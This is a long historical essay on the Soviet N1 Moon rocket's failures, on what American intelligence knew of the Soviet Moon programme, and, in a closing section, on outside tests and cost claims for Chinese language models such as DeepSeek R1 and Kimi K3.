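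The engineers had no good way of finding out how reliable the engines were. The engines on the four rockets that flew were built to fire only once, so the engineers could test only a sample and fly the rest untested. Kuznetsov's proposed deliveries for the third rocket included 30 engines for the first stage and 12 more for testing, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Third time is not charm for the N1*. If each engine had a 95 per cent chance of working, there would be a better than even chance that all 12 test engines passed, but all 30 first-stage engines would work in only about one launch in five.

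The engineers had never fired the complete first stage on the ground, because the programme had no stand big enough and no money to build one. They tested single engines and groups of engines on smaller stands, so they had to learn from the launches how all thirty shook, heated and starved one another of propellant.

### February 1969: a minute of flight

Before the first launch, TsNIIMash, the industry's main research institute, estimated the rocket's chances from the failure records of 30 earlier Soviet missiles and launchers. It put the probability that the flight would complete all its tasks at barely one per cent, or 16 per cent on the most hopeful assumptions. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed the institute and was also the chief censor of space news, thought presenting such a number would be political suicide. He had his staff leave out failures caused by poor quality control and operators'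 mistakes, which raised the figure to 67 per cent.

The State Commission met even that with silence, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight*. Pilyugin said nobody could approve a launch with such a high risk of failure. He proposed that the commission disregard the statistics and rely on each manager's personal assurance that his system would work. Most members agreed, including Mozzhorin.

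General Kurushin, the commander of the test range, objected to the launch and listed faults in the rocket and the ground equipment. The chairman called a break, and ministers and designers pressed Kurushin and his superiors to reconsider. They agreed on condition that the faults were fixed first. The officers who had run the final tests knew of many unsolved problems, but officials had left their names off the list of required signatories for the launch papers.

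The rocket took off on 21 February 1969. A third of a second later KORD picked up electrical interference, misread it as a pump spinning too fast, and shut down a healthy engine and the one opposite. The other 28 had enough thrust to continue. Then vibration broke a small measuring pipe on one engine, and 25 seconds into the flight a second pipe broke and sprayed kerosene into the tail, where hot gas set it alight. The fire burned through the cable insulation, stray current entered KORD's wiring, and 68.7 seconds after lift-off KORD shut down all the remaining engines. The rocket fell 52 kilometres from the pad. The Space Review notes that American intelligence missed the launch.

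Mishin put the failure down to chance, and many of the engineers were cheerful because the rocket had at least flown. The engineers separated KORD's signal and data cables, wrapped vulnerable parts in asbestos and stopped KORD from acting on one of its less reliable measurements.

### July 1969: the pad destroyed

At a preparatory meeting on 29 May, Mishin's deputy Boris Chertok, who was responsible for KORD, admitted that it could still issue random commands if fire damaged its cables. Viktor Litvinov, the ministry official chairing the meeting, told him not to mention this to the State Commission the next day. Vladimir Barmin, who had built the launch complex, asked what would happen if the same failure came 50 seconds earlier. He wanted to block the automatic shutdown for the first 15 to 20 seconds so that a failing rocket would at least clear the pad. After an argument, he too agreed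 to say nothing to the commission.

Five weeks later, on the night of 3 July, the oxygen pump of engine 8 on the second N1 exploded 0.25 seconds before lift-off. RussianSpaceWeb's *Largest explosion in space history rocks Tyuratam* describes how the rocket climbed to about 200 metres while fire spread through its tail. KORD then shut down all the engines but one, and the remaining engine tipped the rocket over. It fell back onto the pad 23 seconds after lift-off with most of its propellant still on board.

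The launch crews had evacuated the area, and nobody died. The blast wrecked the pad, threw a 400-kilogram gas tank onto a roof four kilometres away and broke windows up to 40 kilometres away. Published estimates of its force range from about 5 tonnes of TNT to 250 tonnes, the figure given by Air & Space Magazine. General Kamanin, the head of cosmonaut training, wrote in a diary entry quoted by Smithsonian Magazine that the failure meant a further delay of a year or a year and a half. The next launch came almost two years later, and the pad was unusable until 1972.

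Kuznetsov's engineers said a foreign object must have got into the pump. Invention & Technology repeats a version in which it was a stray bolt. The investigators never proved this, and when Ustinov asked Glushko, Glushko replied that he did not believe in supernatural forces throwing objects into pumps. Another theory was that the pump's rotor had shifted slightly, rubbed against its casing and struck a spark in pure oxygen. If so, any of the engines might fail the same way, and officials could not accept that without halting the whole lunar programme.

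The engineers fitted filters to the next rocket's propellant lines and installed a fire-suppression system. They also blocked the emergency shutdown for the first 50 seconds, as Barmin had suggested.

### June 1971: the rocket that spun

The third N1 took off on 27 June 1971, and all thirty engines worked. Within half a second the rocket began to turn around its long axis. The small steering nozzles swung as far as they could but did not stop it. At about 48 seconds the rocket was so far off course that the air began to tear it apart, and the top broke away. KORD shut down the engines at 50.1 seconds, as soon as the block on shutdown expired. The two lower stages fell about 20 kilometres from the pad and left a crater 15 metres deep. According to Chertok, without the block they would have come down about a kilometre away and probably destroyed the launch complex again.

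The investigators concluded that the exhaust from thirty engines had swirled around the base of the rocket and twisted it harder than anyone had calculated. They thought earlier flights had not shown the effect because some engines had shut down at or soon after lift-off. Researchers reproduced a twist of about the right strength with a small model in a wind tunnel, but specialists kept studying the problem for years.

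The designers replaced the nozzles with four small steering engines, reshaped the rocket's base and fitted a digital computer, which had arrived years late.

### November 1972: seven seconds short

On 23 November 1972 the fourth N1 flew normally for more than a minute and a half. The six central engines shut down on schedule. The rocket's tail exploded at about 107 seconds, seven seconds before the other 24 engines were due to stop and the second stage was due to take over. The escape system pulled the empty crew cabin clear, and the cabin landed safely.

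According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Failed swan song of the Soviet Moon rocket*, sensors near engine 4 stopped transmitting first, and those on the far side of the stage, 14 metres away, stopped three hundredths of a second later. Most of the investigators concluded from this that engine 4's oxygen pump had burned through and exploded, much as engine 8's had in 1969.

Kuznetsov disagreed, arguing that stopping six engines at once had sent a shock through the propellant lines and burst them, so the fault lay with the rocket's designers. In July 1973 he and a colleague walked out of the final meeting because nobody had finished examining the recovered wreckage. The commission rejected his theory but ordered a gentler shutdown and welded pipe joints for the next rocket, which were the right remedies if he was correct. Invention & Technology gives Kuznetsov's version as fact. The timing evidence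 favours the majority, though Kuznetsov had reason to complain about the unfinished examination.

Much of what historians know about these inquiries comes from the memoirs of Chertok, who told readers not to regard him as a scholarly historian. He blamed his own system for its part in the first failure, which is evidence of his honesty. But he belonged to one side in the later disputes between the rocket's designers and its engine builder.

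### Money, time, rivalry or secrecy?

Mishin blamed a lack of money, saying that the Americans had spent $25 billion on reaching the Moon and his side "almost ten times less". At the official rate of about a dollar to the rouble, the 2.4 billion roubles the Soviets had spent by 1973 are about a tenth of $25 billion. But Siddiqi reckons that a rouble bought as much in this industry as three dollars did in America, which raises the fraction to nearly a third. Either way, the shortage hurt testing most. One Soviet specialist put American spending on test facilities at $15 billion and Soviet spending at about $1 billion.

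NASA fired complete Saturn V stages on the ground, and none of the 13 Saturn Vs failed as the N1s did. A full ground firing of the N1's first stage would probably have broken the pipes that broke in February 1969, and might have exposed the weak pumps. It might even have revealed the twist that ruined the third flight, since the twist began as soon as the rocket left the pad, but only if someone had measured it.

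The late start made the shortage worse. A landing was due in 1967 or 1968, so the programme could hardly have spared the years needed to build such a stand, even with the money. Because of the rivalry between designers, a newcomer then got the engine work, while Glushko kept the main test site.

Secrecy's contribution is harder to judge. The N1 had critics inside the system. Keldysh's commission brought together dozens of specialists, Glushko attacked the engines for years, and Barmin, Chertok and Kurushin all foresaw real dangers. But their warnings often stopped one level below the people who had to decide, or reached them in a softened form. Secrecy made this easier. Mozzhorin could change one per cent to 67 without fear that journalists or legislators would ask how, and no minister would have to explain a crash in public. Secrecy also helped the designers to promise too much, because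 only a few people were allowed to know enough to contradict them.

Secrecy probably made bad decisions harder to correct, but the lack of money and time and the feud over the engines explain more of the N1's failure. The same secrecy covered the R-7 and the Proton, which both failed often at first but became dependable as their designers found the faults through repeated flights. An N1 cost far too much for that, and only four were launched in almost four years. Openness does not guarantee that warnings get through, since the Apollo fire of January 1967 happened in a programme that journalists and Congress watched closely.

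### Would the fifth rocket have flown?

Early in May 1974 Dmitri Ustinov, by then the party secretary in charge of the defence industry, called a meeting on the N1's future without inviting Mishin or Kuznetsov. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket*, the leadership no longer believed that Kuznetsov could make thirty engines work together on flight after flight. Keldysh said that science had no pressing need for the rocket. Mozzhorin argued for one more launch, because new engines had greatly improved its chances of success, but Ustinov had already made up his mind. On 21 May the government removed Mishin and put Glushko in Korolev's old job.

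The fifth rocket was nearly complete and due to fly at the end of the year, and its supporters had a reasonable case for launching it. The fourth had come within seconds of finishing its first-stage burn. The fifth had engines that could fire more than once, so Kuznetsov could test each one before installation, which removed the worst weakness of the earlier rockets.

The successor engines have a mixed flight record. Kuznetsov's staff stored 150 of them for about twenty years, and an American company bought three dozen in the 1990s. In 2013 a pair of these engines lifted the first Antares, an American rocket that carries supplies to the International Space Station. RussianSpaceWeb points out that an engine later exploded on an Antares after far fewer than thirty had flown. The explosion is poor evidence of how the engines would have performed in 1974, though, because they had spent some forty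 years in storage.

The first stage of the fifth N1 might well have worked. The second and third stages would then have fired in flight for the first time, and nobody could know how they would behave. Even the optimists wanted about three successful flights before a landing, so a Soviet landing would have come years after the Americans had returned from the Moon.

Glushko ordered the finished rockets and the parts for several more to be broken up. People around Tyuratam used the pieces as sheds, garden shelters and playground equipment. Glushko then proposed a new family of giant rockets for a base on the Moon. They would burn kerosene and liquid oxygen.

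## What the United States saw of the Moon programme, and what the public believed

American satellites photographed the N1's launch site throughout the project, from the first barracks in 1963 to the last rocket on the pad in the winter of 1973–74. Analysts in Washington worked out from these pictures that the Soviet Union was building a rocket as big as the American Saturn V and would probably not land on the Moon before Apollo. They missed the first launch, and at the time they did not know why the work went so slowly. Little of what they knew reached the public, and after 1969 many people in the West came to believe that there had been no race.

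### Barracks in the desert

When President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, the CIA could not tell him whether the Soviets had the same goal. A month earlier, the intelligence agencies had estimated that cosmonauts might land on the Moon in about 1969 at the earliest. The historians Dwayne Day and Asif Siddiqi call this estimate a guess in their 2003 article for the magazine Spaceflight, which draws on declassified files and interviews. The agencies had no evidence of a Soviet landing programme, because none existed yet.

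The analysts also did not know what such evidence would look like, so they asked NASA. In November 1962 NASA told them that tests of a big rocket would look much the same whether or not it was meant for the Moon, so the Soviets might give no clear sign of a landing programme until shortly before they landed. In April 1963 Sherman Kent, whose board wrote the estimates, told the CIA's director that he still could not say whether the Soviets were racing. But he kept to the earlier view that they probably would race, according to the text published by The Black Vault (2020), a website that collects declassified documents.

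In the spring and summer of 1963, satellites photographed H-shaped barracks being built at Tyuratam, enough to house a very large construction team. The photo-interpreters called the place a "new support area", but they did not know what it would support. They suspected a link with crewed spaceflight because the site was close to the pad Gagarin had used. Workers were cutting rough tracks towards that pad, which shortened the journey from 19 kilometres to less than four. In April 1964, with two enormous buildings under construction, the interpreters named the site Complex J. That September they saw the start of a huge pit. Another CIA office asked whether it might be for missiles, and the interpreters replied that it was far larger than any missile silo.

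Meanwhile a senior Soviet official had denied that there was a Moon programme. In July 1963 the British astronomer Bernard Lovell, just back from a tour of Soviet space facilities, wrote to NASA's deputy head, Hugh Dryden. He reported that Keldysh, the Academy's president, had told him the Soviet Union had rejected a crewed Moon landing, "at least for the time being". The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs* explains that Keldysh was telling the truth, as the N1 was then a rocket for space stations and military payloads. But four days after Lovell's letter, Korolev sent Soviet space leaders a paper that put the Moon first among the N1's purposes, and a little over a year later the government secretly ordered a landing. American newspapers took the letter to mean that NASA was racing itself and wasting taxpayers' money, and people kept saying so long after Keldysh's statement had stopped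 being true.

Sayre Stevens, who followed Soviet space systems for the CIA, also found no evidence of a landing programme and said so in a 1963 report. In a second version in 1964, he argued that work at Complex J was too slow for a race and was better explained by a large space station. The CIA did not issue either version, even in secret. Stevens suspected that his superior, Albert Wheelon, was protecting NASA, whose administrator, James Webb, was telling people that the Soviets were competing. Wheelon did not remember the episode. He said he would not have hesitated to undercut Webb, but would have wanted to be very sure of a judgement that could change national policy. Stevens conceded that his case had been thin. He was right about the slow pace, but his second report would have been wrong about the purpose of the work once the Soviet government had ordered a landing, so Wheelon's caution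 was reasonable.

The pace was slow because money was short. In May 1964 Korolev warned Leonid Brezhnev that the funds for the launch complex were almost gone and that construction would stop within days. Satellite photographs could not show a budget dispute, and the CIA knew little about the people involved. Its report of December 1964 named the doctors who published papers but showed the programme's leadership as a hypothetical box. The Space Review notes that Korolev's name appears in the report only once, as the presumed designer of a launcher, and that the analysts did not know about the system of design bureaus. Stevens later said that "a big war" among the chief designers had been going on without his knowledge.

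### Inferring a rocket from its launch pad

In January 1965 the agencies estimated that the Soviets were developing a rocket with about five million pounds of thrust, which would probably not fly before 1967. They thought it might be for a space station but could also be used for a Moon landing. They concluded that landing before Apollo was probably not a Soviet objective. They did not know that the decree of August 1964 had ordered the Soviet programme to do so.

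Later that year the analysts again arrived at a thrust of five million pounds, this time by working from the new Proton rocket. They estimated the Proton's thrust at about two and a half million pounds and reasoned that a landing would need a rocket twice as powerful. The Space Review admires this as a deduction from very little evidence. The deduction was sound, but the analysts had already seen the pit at Complex J, so they knew that a much bigger rocket was coming. Their figure was also only half the N1's actual thrust.

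In October 1965 CIA economists tried to estimate the cost of the whole programme from its buildings. Using Soviet construction prices, they valued Complex J at $300 million to $360 million, not much less than NASA's Moon launch complex in Florida. The Florida complex accounted for slightly more than 2 per cent of Apollo's cost, and the economists assumed that Complex J would account for 2 to 3 per cent of the Soviet programme's cost. This gave a total of $10 billion to $18 billion.

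The low end of this range was about right. The published history of Energia, the company that grew out of Korolev's bureau, puts spending on the whole programme at 3.6 billion roubles by the start of 1973, including 2.4 billion for the rocket. At Siddiqi's rate of three dollars to the rouble, the total is about $10.8 billion. The estimating method was less reliable than this result suggests, because it assumed Soviet spending followed the American pattern. For example, NASA had paid for a stand to test the complete first stage, but the Soviets had not.

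The missing test stand puzzled the analysts for years. They searched the satellite photographs for one like NASA's and found none. They decided that the launch pads might double as test stands, since the pads were nearly the same size as the American stand in Alabama. Stevens wondered whether the Soviets meant to cluster many small rockets that they had already tested. A NASA booster expert told him that so many engines would never work together, and Stevens more or less dropped the idea. The expert was right about the difficulty, but the Soviets tried it anyway with the N1's thirty engines.

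Curved tracks at the site also misled the analysts, who took them as evidence that a tall gantry would carry the rocket upright to the pad, as NASA did with the Saturn V. But the Soviets had chosen to assemble the N1 lying down, because a building tall enough to assemble it upright would have cost too much. Stevens later said he had been too influenced by what he could see of NASA's methods.

In September 1965 Webb asked the CIA how likely the Soviets were to compete with Apollo. Kent drafted a reply saying that they were probably not working to Apollo's schedule, though they could land in about mid-1969 at the earliest. According to The Space Review's *Inconstant Moon*, the CIA never sent the reply and gave the question to a new advisory panel. The panel could not tell whether the Soviets were planning a landing or a large space station. It said that if they were planning a landing, they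 were "from 0 to 18 months behind".

The Space Review calls this answer remarkably accurate. It was accurate for first launches, since the N1 first flew fifteen months after the Saturn V. But the real gap was much wider, because the N1 never matched the Saturn V's successful first flight.

In February 1966, as construction advanced, a satellite photographed a five-storey structure inside the pit, with three trenches to carry away the exhaust. The CIA told President Johnson that the pads could handle ten million pounds of thrust, which was about right. It listed a Moon landing, planetary probes and large space stations as possible uses. In March 1967 the agencies estimated the thrust at between 8 and 16 million pounds. They expected a landing attempt in 1970 or 1971, and no earlier than the second half of 1969. They thought this was probably too late to compete with Apollo.

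A month earlier the Soviet government had ordered that the N1 fly by September 1967 and that a cosmonaut land on the Moon by December 1968. General Kamanin wrote in his diary that these dates were "anything but realistic". The American forecast was more accurate than the official Soviet plan, so obtaining the plan might have made the forecast worse.

### The rocket appears

CIA analysts had nicknamed the rocket "Big Mother" before they ever saw it. On 11 December 1967 a CORONA satellite photographed it standing on one of the pads, white and shaped like a rifle bullet. It was a full-size model for checking the equipment, and the launch crews took it back indoors the next day. According to The Space Review's *Under a Red Moon*, Johnson's briefers correctly told him it was probably a mock-up. They added that the Soviets seemed to be "wasting no time", but the first launch was still fourteen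 months away.

By August 1968 the CIA had sharp GAMBIT pictures of the N1. *Dagger of the mind* (Vick and Day, 2016) describes one that went to Johnson eleven days after the satellite took it. The caption gave the rocket's height as about 335 feet (102 metres), within 3 per cent of the actual 105 metres. Analysts had underestimated the N1's power by half before they saw it, but afterwards they overestimated it. In June 1969 the agencies credited it with 12 to 14 million pounds of thrust, when it had about ten million. They put its payload to low Earth orbit at 136 tonnes, over 40 per cent more than the roughly 95 tonnes its designers hoped for.

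In April 1968 US intelligence analysts pushed back the likely date of a Soviet landing to late 1971 or 1972, and warned that the Soviets would probably try to send a crew around the Moon without landing, to make Apollo look less impressive. The CIA saw the N1 on its pad again in December 1968, and early in January 1969 it told Johnson that the first test flight could come within the next few months.

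### A launch that looked like a cancellation

On 21 February 1969, the day the first N1 flew and crashed, the NSA issued a summary headed "Major Soviet Space Event Cancelled".

NSA analysts had been following the ships that the Soviets used to track spacecraft over the oceans. A launch usually followed soon after these ships put to sea, and their positions indicated what kind of launch it would be. The NSA first expected a flight around the Moon on 17 February, then on the 21st or 22nd. When two of the ships began to move away, the analysts concluded that the Soviets had postponed the launch.

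The Soviets had in fact launched two rockets. A Proton carrying a lunar rover blew up on 19 February, and the N1 followed two days later. The Space Review's *A taste of Armageddon (part 1)* explains that the NSA was expecting only one launch. Ships leave their stations when a launch is cancelled, but also when a rocket crashes a minute after take-off and there is nothing to track, so the analysts could not tell from the ships' movements which had happened. In one cable they said that a rocket might have taken off and failed very early, but they thought a cancellation more likely.

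Other kinds of intelligence should have helped but did not. The N1 did not climb high enough for the American radar in Turkey to detect it. The pad was undamaged, and the rocket came down far out in the steppe, where the photo-interpreters had no reason to look.

In June 1969, four months after the crash, the agencies wrote in a new estimate that there was "no evidence that the program is experiencing major technical difficulties". This was literally true, but the lack of evidence meant little because the agencies had poor means of detecting a rocket that failed early and away from the pad. They believed the rocket had not flown yet, and noted that they had expected it to fly soon after mid-1968.

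Missing one failure made little difference to their main conclusion. They ruled out a Soviet landing in 1970 and thought one unlikely before 1972 because of how many steps the Soviets still had to complete, including a successful flight of the rocket. However, a reader who wanted to know whether the rocket worked would have been misled.

### The wrecked pad

The second N1 fell back onto its pad on the night of 3 July 1969. The next evening cosmonauts attended the Independence Day party at the American embassy in Moscow, where the astronaut Frank Borman was a guest. Some of them had seen the explosion, but they said nothing about it.

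A CORONA satellite photographed the launch site on 3 August. The film had to return to Earth and go to Kodak in New York for processing, so the photo-interpreter Jack Rooney did not put it under his microscope in Washington until the middle of the month, about three weeks after Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin got back from the Moon. A dark smudge covered one of the pads, the grilles over the flame trenches had gone, and one of the two lightning towers was down. Rooney swore so loudly that his colleagues came to look.

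Rooney may have known where to look. Dino Brugioni, a senior official at the photographic centre, recalled that seismic sensors around the Soviet Union had already picked up a large explosion. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 4)*, citing a CIA report from that August, adds that intercepted communications may also have alerted the agencies. According to the report, the second pad seemed intact, so the Soviets could launch again fairly soon, but they took almost two years to do so.

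Sources disagree about whether anyone in the West knew of the February launch, and no released document settles the matter. Spaceflight reports that Britain's intelligence service, MI6, apparently knew of it, perhaps from a spy or from the sound of the explosion, but does not say how or when it found out. RussianSpaceWeb adds that American intelligence reportedly refused to believe that the launch had happened. Stevens doubted the whole story because the British would have enjoyed telling the Americans something they had missed, though he allowed that the British might have picked up some other clue.

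The accounts of the wreckage conflict too. Stevens remembered that after the July explosion analysts searched further from the pads and found debris from another rocket, but could not tell when it had fallen. The Space Review's articles on the NSA cables and on Johnson's briefings say that satellites never spotted the debris because it was too scattered. Stevens was speaking 34 years later about work in a division he had left, so his memory is weak evidence. If the analysts did find the debris, they did not count it as a launch. In November 1972 the NSA described the fourth N1 launch as the third, according to The Space Review's *Big Bird and the Big Mother*.

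The United States detected both of the last two N1 launches. After the failure of June 1971, the agencies thought a landing before 1975 or 1976 highly unlikely, but they had "little doubt" that the Soviets still meant to try. In December 1973 they wrote that a landing was still possible by the end of the decade. That winter, satellites saw crews moving rockets to and from the pads, including the rebuilt one. Five months after the estimate, the Soviet leadership abandoned the N1. The analysts had been slow to believe in the Moon programme at first, and later expected it to last longer than it did. In both cases they were watching construction crews, who kept working regardless of what the leaders in Moscow were about to decide.

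### Webb's Giant

Webb received regular briefings on the Soviet rocket and told the public some of what he learned. In May 1964 he spoke of "some evidence" of a larger Soviet rocket, and in October of "increasing evidence". The Space Review's *Webb's Giant* shows that these remarks closely matched the secret reports of the time. He then said almost nothing about the rocket in public for more than two years, while NASA's budget was at its peak. When two American newspapers reported on it in September 1966, he cut short a tour of Europe to avoid questions.

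Webb spoke up again in July 1967, when Congress was closely examining NASA's spending after the Apollo fire that January. He told a Senate committee that the Soviets were preparing to launch a booster larger than the Saturn V, which would give them "the image and capability" of being ahead for several years. Meanwhile, he said, Apollo was losing 5,000 workers a month. In February 1968 he told a House committee that the Soviet rocket would have more than ten million pounds of thrust.

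Reporters called the Soviet Moon rocket "Webb's Giant", or the "James E. Webb Memorial Rocket". They wondered whether it existed, and Webb could not show them the photographs of it because the government did not admit to having the satellites that took them. The rocket was real, though the reporters were right that it was useful to him.

Webb's account was true but selective. The N1 had more thrust than the Saturn V, but it could carry less. Webb left out the agencies' judgement, made four months before he spoke to the Senate, that the Soviets were probably not trying to beat Apollo. Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the Saturn V, gave the House committee a more balanced picture, saying that the Soviets were "at most a year behind us".

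### How the denial took hold

Soviet officials planned how to deny racing to the Moon before their N1 Moon rocket had flown. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the censor Yuri Mozzhorin drew up a plan on 4 February 1969 for announcing the first launch. He noted that propaganda was already stressing space stations in Earth orbit because the Moon programme was running behind Apollo, and he advised against admitting that a new Moon rocket existed. If the payload reached only Earth orbit, the press would announce a heavy Cosmos satellite. If it set off for the Moon, the press would wait two days and then announce another Zond probe. Either way, the Soviet Union could still deny later that it had been racing to the Moon. The rocket crashed, so the press announced nothing.

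After Apollo 11, *Pravda* claimed that the United States had won a race against itself, and Western media widely repeated this, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret at Complex J* (2004). Walter Cronkite, America's best-known newsreader, was among those who repeated it.

Anyone who read the news closely had reason to doubt it. In October 1969 Keldysh announced that the Soviet effort to land people on the Moon was delayed indefinitely, which implied that there had been one. In November the American press reported the July explosion. TIME's *The Moon Disaster at Tyuratum* correctly gave the rocket's thrust as ten million pounds. It said the rocket had blown up on the pad and killed a number of technicians, though Soviet accounts published later record no deaths. It listed a crewed landing as only one of three possible purposes for the rocket. In 1970 and 1971 newspapers correctly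 reported that the Soviets were testing parts of a lunar craft in Earth orbit.

The denial worked in spite of this, partly because the press reports relied on unnamed intelligence sources and the photographs were secret. The N1 never reached orbit, where amateurs and foreign observatories could have tracked it. From 1971 the Soviets launched a series of space stations, which fitted the claim that stations had always been their aim. Many people had also dismissed the race before Apollo flew. The space writer James Oberg says in *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1990) that by 1963 much of the Western political and media elite had decided it was a fraud. The Soviets did not in fact have a landing programme that year.

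American secrecy helped the Soviet story. The US government could have refuted it with a single photograph of the N1 on its pad, but publishing one would have revealed what American satellites could see. In 1980 *Aviation Week* published an outline drawing of the N1 from a secret 1971 estimate, but presented it as a different, newer rocket.

Some outsiders worked out anyway that the Soviet Union had tried to reach the Moon first, and in 1976 Oberg published an article called "Russia Meant to Win the Space Race". Soviet newspapers confirmed it in 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. *Izvestiya* ran an article headed "How We Didn't Get to the Moon" in August, and *Pravda* followed in October. The first photographs of the N1, which were grainy, also appeared that year. Mishin, Korolev's successor, told *Pravda* that excessive secrecy had been among the programme's problems. The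 official account now more or less matched Golovanov's joke that secrecy had come to hide the fact that the Soviet Union had been overtaken.

The disclosures proved that there had been a race, but many details were still wrong. Oberg's 1990 article describes cosmonauts taking off on a Proton and docking with a lunar craft launched by an N1, whereas the actual plan put everything on one N1. Oberg also wrote that the third N1 fell back onto its pad, but it crashed about 20 kilometres away. Later memoirs and archives corrected such errors, but about a hundred good colour photographs of the N1 remain classified in Russia, according to The Space Review's *Big little rocket*.

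### Did intelligence steady Apollo?

Day argues that intelligence about the Soviet programme steadied Apollo rather than hurrying it. He says that NASA's leaders could take calculated risks and avoid reckless ones because they knew the Soviets were behind, and that presidents and Congress did not abandon Apollo when it became expensive because they knew the Soviets were still trying.

His claim that intelligence did not hurry the landing is well supported. He found nothing in NASA's files to suggest that it did. Kennedy set the deadline in 1961, before the CIA had any evidence of a Soviet Moon programme, and every estimate from 1965 onwards made a Soviet victory look unlikely.

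In August 1968 NASA decided to send Apollo 8 around the Moon instead of testing the lunar lander in Earth orbit as planned. Oberg says that satellite pictures of the N1 and its launch site prompted the change. In October Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told colleagues that the flight was "a direct product" of an intelligence briefing on Soviet plans.

The Space Review argues that Duckett was exaggerating. The lander was late, and NASA did not want to wait for it. People at NASA had already discussed such a flight in the spring, before many worried about a Soviet crew going around the Moon. Duckett also had an interest in crediting his own agency. But he made the claim at the time, and the CIA had warned in April that the Soviets would probably attempt a flight around the Moon. The delay to the lander better explains the decision, but even The Space Review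 accepts that the Soviet flights were a supporting factor. So intelligence probably hurried this one mission a little.

The evidence that the intelligence made NASA more careful is weak. The agencies had twice told the government in 1965 that the Soviets were not ahead, yet in January 1967 three astronauts died in a capsule that NASA was testing in a hurry. Apollo was already going as fast as its managers thought safe, and the reassuring intelligence did not slow it down. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the intelligence steadied the schedule or had no effect on it.

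Day's argument about money is stronger. Webb used the Soviet rocket to defend his budget, and The Space Review calls it his insurance against cancellation. His budget was still cut, as his complaint about the lost workers shows. Day also suggests that Kennedy's interest in Apollo faded in late 1963 because there was no evidence of a Soviet programme. That is possible, but Kennedy was also worried about the cost, and Johnson kept Apollo going in 1964, when the CIA still did not know what Complex J was for.

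The two effects that Day describes also required different messages. NASA's managers would stay calm only if they believed that the Soviets were well behind, but Congress would keep paying only if it believed that the Soviets might still win. Webb could publicly warn Congress of a Soviet win because the estimates that put the Soviets behind were secret.

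## Chinese language models since DeepSeek: claims and outside tests

American analysts in the 1960s could not test Soviet rockets themselves. Chinese companies, by contrast, now publish many of their best language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code, so anyone with enough computing power can download and test them. Most outside estimates since 2025 have put Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American models on public release. Outsiders know much less about how the companies made their models, what failed during development, and whether they have better ones they haven't released.

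### The $5.6 million model

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 was also open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that make the model work. The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". A week after the release, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

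Much of the alarm came from one figure, $5.576 million. It was for training V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek had made R1, but many people took it to be the full cost of R1. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 calculates the figure from 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report states that the figure covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1.

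Outsiders could check part of this claim. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (one of the model's weights) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek said it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

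That works out to about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip over 2.788 million chip-hours, or a third of the H800's rated speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. A competent team could reach that rate, so the claim was plausible. But the weights can be used to confirm only the number of parameters, because the model would be the same size if DeepSeek had trained V3 on twice as much text at twice the cost.

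The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, which DeepSeek never confirmed. The estimate is consistent with the smaller figure, which was the cost of using some of those machines for about two months. In September 2025 a DeepSeek paper in *Nature* put the cost of the extra training for R1 at $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older. He thought it had cost a good deal less to train than they had, but that the saving was far smaller than people were claiming. Amodei had an interest in saying so, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for stricter limits on chip exports to China. But a later comparison by SemiAnalysis also found V3 about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which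 was then seven months old.

R1 was closer to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 130 days behind, counting from the day in September 2024 when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The comparison with Sputnik was therefore misleading, since Sputnik was the first artificial satellite and R1 followed an existing kind of model. But the comparison was apt in that information about both was public before they caused alarm. The Soviet magazine *Radio* had printed Sputnik's frequencies months before the launch, and DeepSeek had published its cost figure a month before the markets fell. The investors' fear also proved wrong, as demand for chips kept growing and Nvidia's shares recovered within months.

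### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested leading Chinese models since 2025. Its first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. CAISI found that DeepSeek trailed on performance, cost, security and adoption. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Despite DeepSeek's reputation for low cost, one American model performed about as well for 35 per cent less.

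In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at its release. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. According to Digital Today, CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five areas and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

The next Chinese model, from June 2026, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, the paper compared it to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

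CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations recalled in an interview with the council's Froman that Moonshot had claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models. The institutes' *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only the model's ability to attack computer systems, and found it well below that of the leading models.

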